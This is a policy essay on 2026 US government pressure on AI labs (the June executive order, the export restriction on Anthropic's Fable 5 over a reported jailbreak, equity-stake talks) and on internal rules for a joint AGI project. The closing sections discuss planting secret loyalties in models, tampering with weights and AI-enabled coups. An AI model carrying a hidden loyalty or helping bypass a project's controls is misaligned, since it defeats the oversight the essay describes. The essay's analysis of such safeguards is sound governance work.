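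Inside a joint project, the executive branch's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide what is lawful. A company that accepted the phrase "all lawful uses" would have to rely on Congress or the courts for any further limit, which might not know what the project was doing.

### The June executive order

On June 2, Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it because he didn't like "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks and other technology leaders called him (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Officials had considered a 90-day review, but the signed order allows at most 30 days.

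Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and set a threshold for concern. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the NSA consults other officials, then decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and intellectual property protections.

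Trump explicitly ruled out using his executive order on government review of AI models to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A lab therefore breaks no rule if it doesn't share its model with the government before release.

Some executives doubt that they have much choice. According to The Cairo Review, several reportedly believe that officials expect early access to advanced models and continuous consultation about major launches. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, warns that participation may be "de facto mandatory" because a lab that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

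The NSA may have a conflict of interest when it assesses models. It both defends government networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to use the hacking abilities it is supposed to assess. If it found that a new model could get into Chinese networks, it would have a reason to keep that model away from companies that might use it to fix the same weaknesses. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but a lab that hands over its model has to trust that the agency's interest in using it won't affect the assessment.

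### Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on one company, Anthropic. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had launched both days earlier. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is the public version, and Mythos 5 goes to vetted organizations without some of the safeguards against hacking.

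The department's restrictions covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic had no easy way to sort its users by nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone.

Anthropic said that officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards on Fable 5, but had given the company no evidence or details. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly warned officials about the problem. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells its models, so it probably wasn't simply trying to hurt a competitor. Anthropic said the flaw was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. Much of the evidence is classified or disputed, so outsiders can't say who was right.

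The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not the June order. According to a guide by the technology firm Digital Applied (2026), it used an "is informed" notice, which lets it tell a particular company that it needs a license without first writing a general rule. Trump's promise not to create a licensing requirement applied only to powers under the June order, so it didn't protect Anthropic from a license requirement under another law.

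Export controls were an odd tool for this problem. If criminals could get past Fable 5's safeguards, American ones could do so as easily as foreign ones, but the department's order didn't restrict Americans' access. The restriction affected everyone only because Anthropic couldn't separate American users from foreign ones. Officials may have chosen export controls because they were available and fast, which is a reason to expect other officials to use them the same way.

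The department lifted the requirement on June 30, after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer that the company no longer needed a license, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026) called the restrictions potentially onerous. The administration had therefore used a compulsory power to obtain promises that were voluntary under the June order.

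The German broadcaster DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Dislike of one company was therefore at most part of their motive.

### How a lab could refuse

A joint project would strengthen at least five of the ways the government can pressure the labs. How far a lab could resist each one depends on what it kept outside the project.

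The Pentagon first tried to use contracts to pressure the labs. Anthropic could refuse its terms because it had many private customers, which is presumably why Hegseth went after those too. If Lin's ruling survives, a lab that rejects a contract term may lose a lot of military business, but the government can't order its other customers to leave. In a joint project, the contract would cover the lab's most important work, and walking out could mean leaving the weights and many of the researchers behind. A lab could still refuse if the founding agreement let it leave with a copy of the weights, though officials would probably oppose such a clause on security grounds.

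Officials could remove a critic from the project by withdrawing that person's security clearance. Everyone with access to a secure project would need one, including the lab's representatives on the project's board. American courts have been very reluctant to review such decisions since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988. The lab would be safer if it could name a replacement who already had a clearance, and if someone outside the project heard appeals. It could also keep part of its research at sites where staff don't need clearances, so that losing one wouldn't end a person's career.

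Secrecy makes the other decisions harder to challenge. Lin could rule against the Pentagon because she could read its reasons. Anthropic got no such ruling over Fable 5, because officials gave it no specifics to dispute. The tests under the June order are classified, so a lab that fails one may be unable to explain publicly why it thinks the result is wrong. A lab can protect itself by paying for its own safety tests, which officials generally can't classify. In a joint project, officials could classify most of the results, so the lab would need a guaranteed right to take its objections to Congress or a judge.

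Labs are least able to resist government control over releases. Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans if it had known which customers were American, so a lab could partly protect itself by checking customers' nationality, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people. Suing would help little unless Congress let judges review export controls properly and made them rule within days. If a joint project required both sides to approve a release, officials could block it without an export order by withholding their approval.

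Officials could also use access to chips and electricity to pressure a lab, though they didn't in any of these episodes. An official could slow a permit for a power line without mentioning a disagreement about a model. A lab with data centers already running could hold out for some time, and state and local governments, rather than federal officials, issue many of the permits. The president might still redirect the lab's computing power under the Defense Production Act, though he would have to make formal findings first. If the project's data centers were on federal land, the lab would need the government's permission to keep using them. It could then refuse officials' demands only if it had enough computing power elsewhere to continue its research.

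In 2026, these powers were split among officials who didn't act together. The Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems while one of its own agencies reportedly used Mythos, and Commerce was negotiating with Anthropic, which the Pentagon called a danger. Anthropic could sue one department and work with another. A joint project would probably have a single director or a small committee speaking for the government. That office could offer a lab faster permits in return for its vote on the model spec, and threaten to revoke its clearances if the lab refused.

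## What power lab leaders gain over the government

Officials can carry out a threat against a lab only if they can manage without its models. Lab leaders also know their models better than any regulator does and decide how the models behave, and some of them can get the president on the phone.

### Dependence on one supplier

Much of the Pentagon's AI work seems to have run on Claude when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February 2026, although he said the department had plenty of other vendors. It did have contracts with other companies. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the Pentagon had announced $200 million contracts with four leading AI companies, including Google and Elon Musk's xAI. On June 15, 2026, three and a half months after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows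 off Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), it added that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", which more or less concedes that it had been.

Trump had allowed six months for the change, until late August, but the Pentagon was still moving its classified work in mid-September. The lawsuits may explain some of the delay, but the department needed more than half a year to drop one supplier even with the president's backing and OpenAI willing to replace it.

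The Pentagon dropped Anthropic without ever accepting the company's two limits. When a rival can replace a supplier, the supplier has leverage over the government only for about as long as the switch takes.

A lab can also withhold a service, but it can't easily take back a model the military has already installed. Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off on the Pentagon's systems. It could withhold the next model, and that threat gets stronger as the installed one goes out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that Anthropic limited Mythos to chosen partners. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of banks to discuss the risks Mythos posed.

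Anthropic was blacklisted, but it was back in talks with the White House within about two months because it had a model that nobody else did. The model didn't protect the company from the license requirement in June.

In a joint project, the government would have no rival lab to turn to if the only team that could train the next model refused to continue, and replacing that team might take years. Officials might also find it hard to dismiss a leader whose staff were loyal. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board agreed to reinstate him. This source of power would shrink as AI systems took over the research.

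### Tests and the model spec

Officials need to know what a model can do before they can decide whether it is too dangerous to release, and the lab usually knows first. Labs don't have to submit models for federal review, and the government's own ability to test them is fragile. Mueller reports that after Trump signed his June order, officials told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop its similar work while they put the order into effect. Developers would still test their own models under Anthropic's proposal for outside evaluators.

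A lab that tests its own model chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and when to report. If a test finds no ability to design a pathogen, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions and too little time. Someone who helped train the model has a much better chance of telling which. An official who wants to block a release may therefore have to argue from evidence the lab produced, against people who understand it better. This probably gives labs real influence over decisions, but that influence is hard to document because there is no record of tests that were never run.

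Writing the model spec gives a lab influence at an earlier point. The administration's July 2025 AI plan called for leading models to be "founded on American values" but, as Fortune (2025) noted, didn't specify which ones. That leaves the companies to decide, and their choices sometimes have unexpected results. In February 2024, Google's image generator drew Black, Asian and Native American men when users asked for an American Founding Father. In July 2025, the same month the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI, the company had to remove posts in which its Grok chatbot praised Hitler.

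A slight bias in how a model summarizes intelligence reports, or in which options it lists first, would be hard to notice, and a secret loyalty to lab leaders would be harder still. If thousands of officials draft their memos with one model, the company's spec for how that model should behave becomes something like their staff manual. At present an official can compare answers from two companies' models. A single project would end that unless it deliberately kept a second model trained by different people.

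### The shareholding talks

Labs could also gain power over the government by making it a part owner. According to Mueller, OpenAI first pitched the idea in 2025. In April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own much more of the big AI companies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that humanity should benefit from AI's wealth because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. On June 18, 2026, he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and is unlikely to become law.

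The stock would go into a fund worth about $7 trillion, according to Bernie Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5 percent a year would give every American a little over $1,000. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could use them to block decisions it thought harmful. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI work so that the public owned half of it.

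Trump took up the idea of public stakes in AI companies before Sanders published his text. On June 5 he told reporters about concepts in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, though Trump was discussing voluntary stakes and Sanders a compulsory tax. The title of Hale (2026), *'It would make 'em rich'*, comes from Trump's description of what a stake would do for the American people.

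Trump's claim that he was speaking to the major AI firms caught several leading firms off guard, four people familiar with the matter told the Washington Examiner (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). He promised a meeting with 12 or 15 executives, but it hadn't taken place by June 17. His cabinet hadn't agreed on a design. Bessent wanted to put the shares in Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea of government equity. David Sacks, who had recently left his job as the White House's AI adviser, publicly opposed it and called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

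In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). OpenAI wanted other labs to give a similar share, but Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't indicated that they would. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had told Sanders he wanted the public to hold equity in AI companies but couldn't support 50 percent.

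Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's offer came days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6. The Financial Times, as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, reported that the purpose was to "secure good relations with the administration and address political blowback". Investors told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt. If the Financial Times is right about the motive, the offer is better evidence that OpenAI needs the government's goodwill than that it has power over the government.

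A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House hadn't discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), though Thierer's essay had counted Anthropic among the companies in talks. Anthropic's own plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, depends on how many people lose their jobs. If unemployment reached 5 percent, the plan would let more people open government-backed investment accounts and let the accounts hold more kinds of assets. It lists sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing only for an "unprecedented" level of unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has also said it is exploring a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector.

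Neither the White House nor any lab had announced an agreement by early December. A deal would probably need an act of Congress, and no one has settled how a company would legally transfer the shares. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, so issuing new shares to the government would now dilute public investors' holdings.

### What 5 percent would be worth

When the Financial Times reported the offer, 5 percent of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion, based on a March valuation of $852 billion. Investors have since valued the company at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At that valuation, the same share is worth $62.5 billion.

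Anthropic is worth more. At its offering price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and 5 percent of that is $75 billion. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the close of the first day's trading, and 5 percent of that is $87.5 billion.

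At the higher figure, 5 percent of both companies is worth $150 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $440 to each American. If a fund instead paid out 5 percent of that every year, as Sanders assumes his would, each person would get about $22 a year. The payment could be smaller, because the labs pay no regular dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he doesn't expect them to for a very long time, so a fund would have to sell shares to pay people.

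### Regulating a company the state partly owns

A government that owns part of a lab loses money when it blocks one of that lab's models. Axios raised this point about the OpenAI offer. It matters most for model releases, where officials have the most power over labs. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, told Reuters (via the Financial Express) that a stake makes the government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public.

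A 5 percent stake would put little money at risk relative to the federal budget. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the government would lose about $6 billion, in a year when it spends roughly $7 trillion. The government already has a similar interest because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, although that tax brings in little from companies that lose money. But a 10 percent fall across a fund like Sanders's would cost $700 billion and shrink every voter's annual payment. The plan that shares the gains most widely would therefore also give officials the strongest reason to keep the companies' values high.

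Supporters reply that the public has a right to the gains. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, told Reuters that public infrastructure belongs to citizens and isn't something a billionaire can grab. Sanders would also give the public votes as well as money, and a commission that can stop a decision is less likely to be captured than a government that only collects dividends. That's a reasonable answer to the worry that the state would passively support the companies, but it doesn't remove the financial incentive. The president would nominate the commissioners, and a president facing reelection would know how much a bad quarter had reduced the public's checks.

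A tax on profits or on the use of AI would share the gains with less conflict of interest, because the revenue would come from the whole industry, including companies that don't exist yet. A stake in one lab gives the government a financial interest in that lab beating its competitors. If only OpenAI gave the government shares, the government would profit from OpenAI's sales while deciding whether Anthropic needed an export license.

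A government that owns shares in a lab may also feel pressure to rescue it. OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which argued that buying into such companies amounts to a bailout. Taxpayers would lose nothing at first, because OpenAI would be giving its shares away. But a government that had put those shares in children's accounts would find it very hard to let the company fail. Lenders would know that, so OpenAI could borrow more cheaply than a rival without a public shareholder.

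### The Intel precedent

The administration has done something like this before. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for about $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants already promised to the company into shares. By July 2026 the stake was worth more than $40 billion, because Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent in a strong market for chip stocks. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to take shares in nine companies, including IBM, in return for about $2 billion in grants for quantum computing.

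The government's stake in Intel makes a stake in an AI lab look more plausible than it would have in 2024, but the cases differ. Congress had already appropriated the money for chip factories, and no such law covers AI labs. Intel needed the money, whereas the labs can raise tens of billions privately. Buying 5 percent of OpenAI at its current valuation would cost about seven times as much as the Intel stake did.

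The government also took no board seat at Intel and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. If it wants more control over the labs, it could copy other arrangements, such as its golden share in US Steel, which lets it veto the closing of production facilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SiliconANGLE also suggests that a stake in the labs might let the White House regulate them more actively.

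The most important difference between Intel and OpenAI is what officials have to decide about them. Officials want Intel to build factories in America and rarely have to ask whether one of its chips is too dangerous to sell at home, but they face a question like that at nearly every major OpenAI release. Intel's rising share price shows that the deal made money, but it doesn't show that officials can supervise a company strictly while they profit from it.

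### People who change sides

Labs and the government also exchange staff. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of the defense software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, OpenAI's then chief product officer Kevin Weil, and its former head of research Bob McGrew. They serve part-time and advise the Army on adopting new technology.

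Detachment 201 creates a clear conflict of interest, since Palantir and OpenAI both sell to the military. But it seems to be more a sign of friendly relations than a source of power. Four part-time advisers in one branch of the armed forces have little authority, and no public record connects them to a particular contract or decision.

Advisers inside the White House have had much more influence. Sacks, a former PayPal executive and technology investor, was Trump's top AI adviser until this spring and helped shape federal policy directly. His deputy was Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported in June that Krishnan was leaving too. But an industry background doesn't reliably make an official sympathetic to the labs. Emil Michael, a former senior executive at Uber, led the Pentagon's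 side of the dispute with Anthropic.

Officials have also moved from government to AI companies. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, four months after he retired as head of the National Security Agency. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, went to Anthropic. Officials like these know how agencies buy things and whom to call, and their former colleagues may hope for similar jobs. Any effect on a specific decision would be almost impossible to prove.

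### Phone calls and campaign money

In the clearest case of lab leaders changing a government decision, which involved no money or shares, Trump decided in May to postpone his order on testing advanced models. Kahn (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key role in persuading him, along with Sacks, who had already left his White House post.

A few people who opposed the order got a weaker version within two weeks, though perhaps Trump already disliked the order and the calls only gave him a reason to drop it. Anthropic got no such favor over Fable 5 that month, so this kind of access is uneven and doesn't cover every decision.

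The labs' official lobbying is modest by comparison. OpenAI reported to Congress that it spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3.1 million over the same years. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but most of its business isn't AI models.

Individual donors have given far more. Federal Election Commission filings show that Musk, who founded xAI, spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections. In November 2026 ABC News reported that he regretted spending nearly $500 million on the midterms. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main outside group supporting Trump. The AI industry also funds opposing sides on regulation. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz fund Leading the Future, a group that opposes state AI laws, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave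 $20 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation.

It's hard to find a decision that this money bought. The White House held up GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI's president was among Trump's largest donors. The Congress elected in November seems more supportive of AI regulation than the last one, despite the spending by Musk and Leading the Future. Donations may help donors reach officials, and OpenAI did get gentler treatment than Anthropic. But OpenAI had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, which explains the difference at least as well.

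In a joint project, lab leaders would sit on a committee with officials and could argue for their companies' interests every week. Outsiders would learn about these arguments only if the founding agreement required the committee to keep minutes and show them to someone. Lobbying disclosures cover companies' spending and registered lobbyists, but neither they nor election filings list a chief executive's calls to the president.

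## Whether rules inside the project could bind the people who run it

Officials and company leaders in a joint project could put pressure on each other, but they could also join forces, and people outside the project would then need some other protection. Several researchers have proposed internal rules that would bind the leaders themselves. Whether such rules held would depend on who could rewrite them, who could dismiss the people enforcing them, and whether the project's computers would still work for someone who broke the rules.

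### A board with power from Congress

Hastings-Woodhouse has written the most complete set of internal rules, after interviewing specialists in AI safety and governance. The paper assumes that the US government has already centralized AGI development under its direct control, without arguing for or against doing so. The rules mainly address loss of control over the AI and gross misuse. Concentration of power is outside the paper's scope, although the rules include an office that would plan how to respond if insiders attempted a coup, which might require an emergency shutdown or the army.

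Congress would pass a law creating a civilian board of technical experts, with as much access to data centers, information and staff as the contractors on site. The project would need the board's approval to train a large model at a new scale of compute or to use a new model internally for particular kinds of research.

The board would judge only whether a step was technically safe. Other officials would decide how to use the AI against rivals, or whether to negotiate with China after a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's role partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, but concedes that the two kinds of decision overlap. Board members who feared losing a race might accept more technical risk without realizing it.

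The suggested models for the AGI board are two nuclear safety bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. The president appoints up to five members to each, and the Senate confirms them. On the weapons board, no more than three members can belong to one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The weapons board can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department must answer but can reject. The NRC's decisions are binding, and the AGI board's would be too.

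Hastings-Woodhouse wants to avoid another body like the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy. Four physicists advised that committee, but they weren't full members and it didn't have to follow their advice. Many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed even with those four about using the bomb on Japan.

Choosing the experts would be harder for AI than for nuclear power, because the field doesn't agree on who is an expert in its largest risks. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most hadn't heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. The paper suggests recruiting from the government's AI testing center and independent safety groups. That's sensible, but the president would choose the nominees, and one who wanted to move quickly could find well-qualified people who think the risks are small.

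### Stopping and restarting

The rules make it much easier to stop work than to resume it. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run by going to one designated person. Senior staff would take turns in this job and stay away from the model during their turns, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

The employee would have about an hour to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk team. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Similarly, any Toyota assembly-line worker who sees a fault can pull a cord that stops production.

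Restarting would require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The technical team would also have to present one before pre-training or post-training a model, using it internally, or giving it access to more systems, data or compute. At each point, the project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

| Who | What they could stop | Whether they could restart it |
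| --- | --- | --- |
| Any technical employee | A training run, at once but briefly | No |
| The president | Any training run | Not without the board |
| The board | Training at a new scale, internal use, new permissions | Yes, by a supermajority |
| Internal auditors | Nothing directly, but they report broken rules | No |
| Risk-monitoring team | Nothing directly, but it estimates the danger of each step | No |

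The designated person is one weak point. For security, the data centers would have no outside connection, so even the president's order to halt would have to go through whoever held the job that day, and a plotter would want an ally in that post. A foreign agent on the staff could also stop the work by pretending to be worried. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting employees only request a pause, but thinks the most cautious policy is to let them order one, since a senior person would have to approve any pause longer than about an hour.

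The larger difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for a model far more capable than today's. The NRC can ask a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. AI developers have no comparable calculation, so a board that followed the rules would probably have to delay the project, perhaps for a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this. But if the board blocked the project for months while China seemed to be catching up, a president would probably want to replace it.

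The auditors would check that the project followed its own rules and look for ways its safety methods could fail. They might work under a special inspector general, a type of watchdog that Congress has created for programs such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can demand records and take complaints from whistleblowers. The risk-monitoring team's only job would be to estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people who wanted to proceed didn't also write the estimate. The team would have no established method for making these estimates.

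Employees who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to try to resolve the complaint, not just record it. The employee would stay anonymous, could have someone else speak for them, and could appeal. Federal law already protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove for an AI that hasn't done anything yet. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

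Most of these people would work for the executive branch, though, and the president can dismiss many of its watchdogs. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in one night. The design relies heavily on board members being harder to remove, but the paper doesn't specify who could remove them.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

When Hastings-Woodhouse published the design in September 2025, members of many federal boards had legal protection against dismissal. The Supreme Court ended most of that protection on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

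The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump didn't accuse them of any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost by six votes to three. The justices overruled a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on for decades when it created independent agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use it must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. The Senate can reject a nominee, but Congress can't "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work".

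The ruling was about one agency, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of commissions at will. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) counts the NRC among them. The NRC is the closest model for an AGI board. Congress made it independent in 1974 because the old Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and had regulated it badly. An AGI board would face the same conflict, because it would police a project whose leaders wanted to move fast.

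In June 2025, before the ruling, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chair, with a two-line email. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that no president had ever fired a member of the commission before. A White House spokeswoman said organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Hanson didn't contest his removal, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission* (2026).

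The ruling leaves two possible exceptions. One covers the Federal Reserve. The same day, the court voted five to four to stop Trump, for now, from removing a Fed governor, according to Ballotpedia. The justices based that exception on a historical tradition going back to the first national banks, and an AI board would have no such history.

The other possible exception covers bodies that exercise no executive power, such as one that only investigates and informs Congress. According to The Regulatory Review, only the Federal Reserve and agencies without real power can be independent. Congress could therefore probably give an AGI board binding authority or protect its members from being fired, but not both.

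The court declined to define executive power, so a lawyer could still defend the board by arguing that it would mostly restrain the government's own project, whereas the Federal Trade Commission regulates private companies. But that difference seems, if anything, to strengthen the president's claim to control the project.

The president can't dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress and reviewed the Covid vaccine effort in 2021. The office could tell Congress that the project's leaders had broken a rule, but it couldn't halt a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the office has the technical expertise to judge the project's safety work.

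### Counting the people who must agree

Suppose a hypothetical project's strongest model runs only when the people in charge authorize it, nobody can get around the locks, and AI does all the work after that. The table gives the smallest number of people who would have to agree before someone could use the model against the public.

| Who can authorize use | If nobody can dismiss them | If the president can dismiss them |
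| --- | --- | --- |
| A lone director | 1 | 1 |
| Two people who must both agree | 2 | 2 |
| A nine-member board, by a majority of the members in office | 5 | 2 |
| The same board, if it must have at least three members to act | 5 | 3 |
| A nine-member board that needs five votes even if some seats are empty | 5 | 5 |

A president who wanted to misuse the model could dismiss eight of the nine members and keep the one who agreed. That member would be a majority of the board, so it would protect the public no better than a rule requiring two people to agree. With a quorum of three, the president would have to keep three members and win the votes of two.

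The arrangement in the last row is safer because firing members doesn't reduce the number of votes the project needs. If a president fired five members, approval would be impossible until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement. That would give senators time to ask what had happened, provided the law also barred temporary members.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already has a rule that partly works this way. It needs three commissioners to act, and it had exactly three from August to December 2025, according to Morgan Lewis. Losing one more would have stopped it from making decisions. That is awkward for a body that licenses power plants, but it would be the right result for a board guarding a dangerous model, as long as the model couldn't be used without the board's approval.

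Five members may still vote as one person wishes if they all know they will lose their jobs for refusing. Limiting each party to five of the nine seats would help a little, because the president's party could then supply five votes by itself but not six. A president could still look for sympathetic members outside the party. The Congressional Research Service mentions supermajority votes, quorums and Senate confirmation as tools that Congress can still use, but warns that they could make an agency slow or unable to act.

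The assumption about the locks matters more than any voting rule. If one system administrator can copy the weights, or one researcher can retrain the model to ignore its restrictions, the true figure in every row is one.

### OpenAI's board

A president can't dismiss the directors of a private company, which is a reason to give a joint venture a company board with a veto. But OpenAI's experience in November 2023 is a warning about relying on one. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had clear legal authority to fire its chief executive. On November 17, four of the board's six members removed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them and giving no details.

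Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, which made the employees' threat to leave credible. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Aschenbrenner treats this as proof that the labs' special governance doesn't work. A kinder reading is that hundreds of employees acted as a check on four people who wouldn't explain themselves. Either way, the directors had the votes but couldn't run the company without the staff and investors, who could go elsewhere. The board might have done better if it had published its evidence.

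The staff of a joint AGI project couldn't take the weights or the data centers with them if they quit. Their threat to walk out would therefore be weaker, and the board might find it easier to dismiss a popular director. But if AI systems did the research, the director wouldn't need anyone's loyalty to keep the project running after the board's vote. Before voting, the board would need to have a way to cut off the director's access to the computers.

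### Rules for the AI itself

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes safeguards against power grabs that rely on obedient AI workforces, secret loyalties or exclusive access. Some would apply to the AI, whose model spec would require it to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass the project's security or give a model a secret loyalty. The rule against secret loyalties is needed because inserting one may not be illegal, so requiring the AI to follow the law may not prevent it. AI used in government would not serve the interests of any party or politician.

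The hard cases are those where the spec is unclear. Forethought considers several ways to handle them and finds a danger in each. An AI that follows what the spec's writers intended could be following intentions that nobody else can see in the text. A committee that interprets the spec could use its position to take over. If the AI relies on its own reading of the text, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought's firmest advice is to test models and specs in advance on a huge number of strange cases.

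Legitimate research can also look like sabotage. For example, researchers have to build models with secret loyalties to learn how to detect them. An AI that refused all such work would delay safety research, but always agreeing to it would help a plotter. Forethought suggests allowing the work, logging it and later comparing it with the researcher's official duties. The AI could instead require several people to approve the work, and more people for projects that use a lot of compute.

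Other safeguards would make it harder to tamper with a model:

- Different teams would write the spec, turn it into training data and train the model, so that no team could insert a loyalty alone.
- Several people would review all the code used in development.
- The project would compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places, so that anyone could later check whether the weights had changed.
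- A team of testers would try to steal an unrestricted model or plant a secret loyalty, under conditions as realistic as possible.

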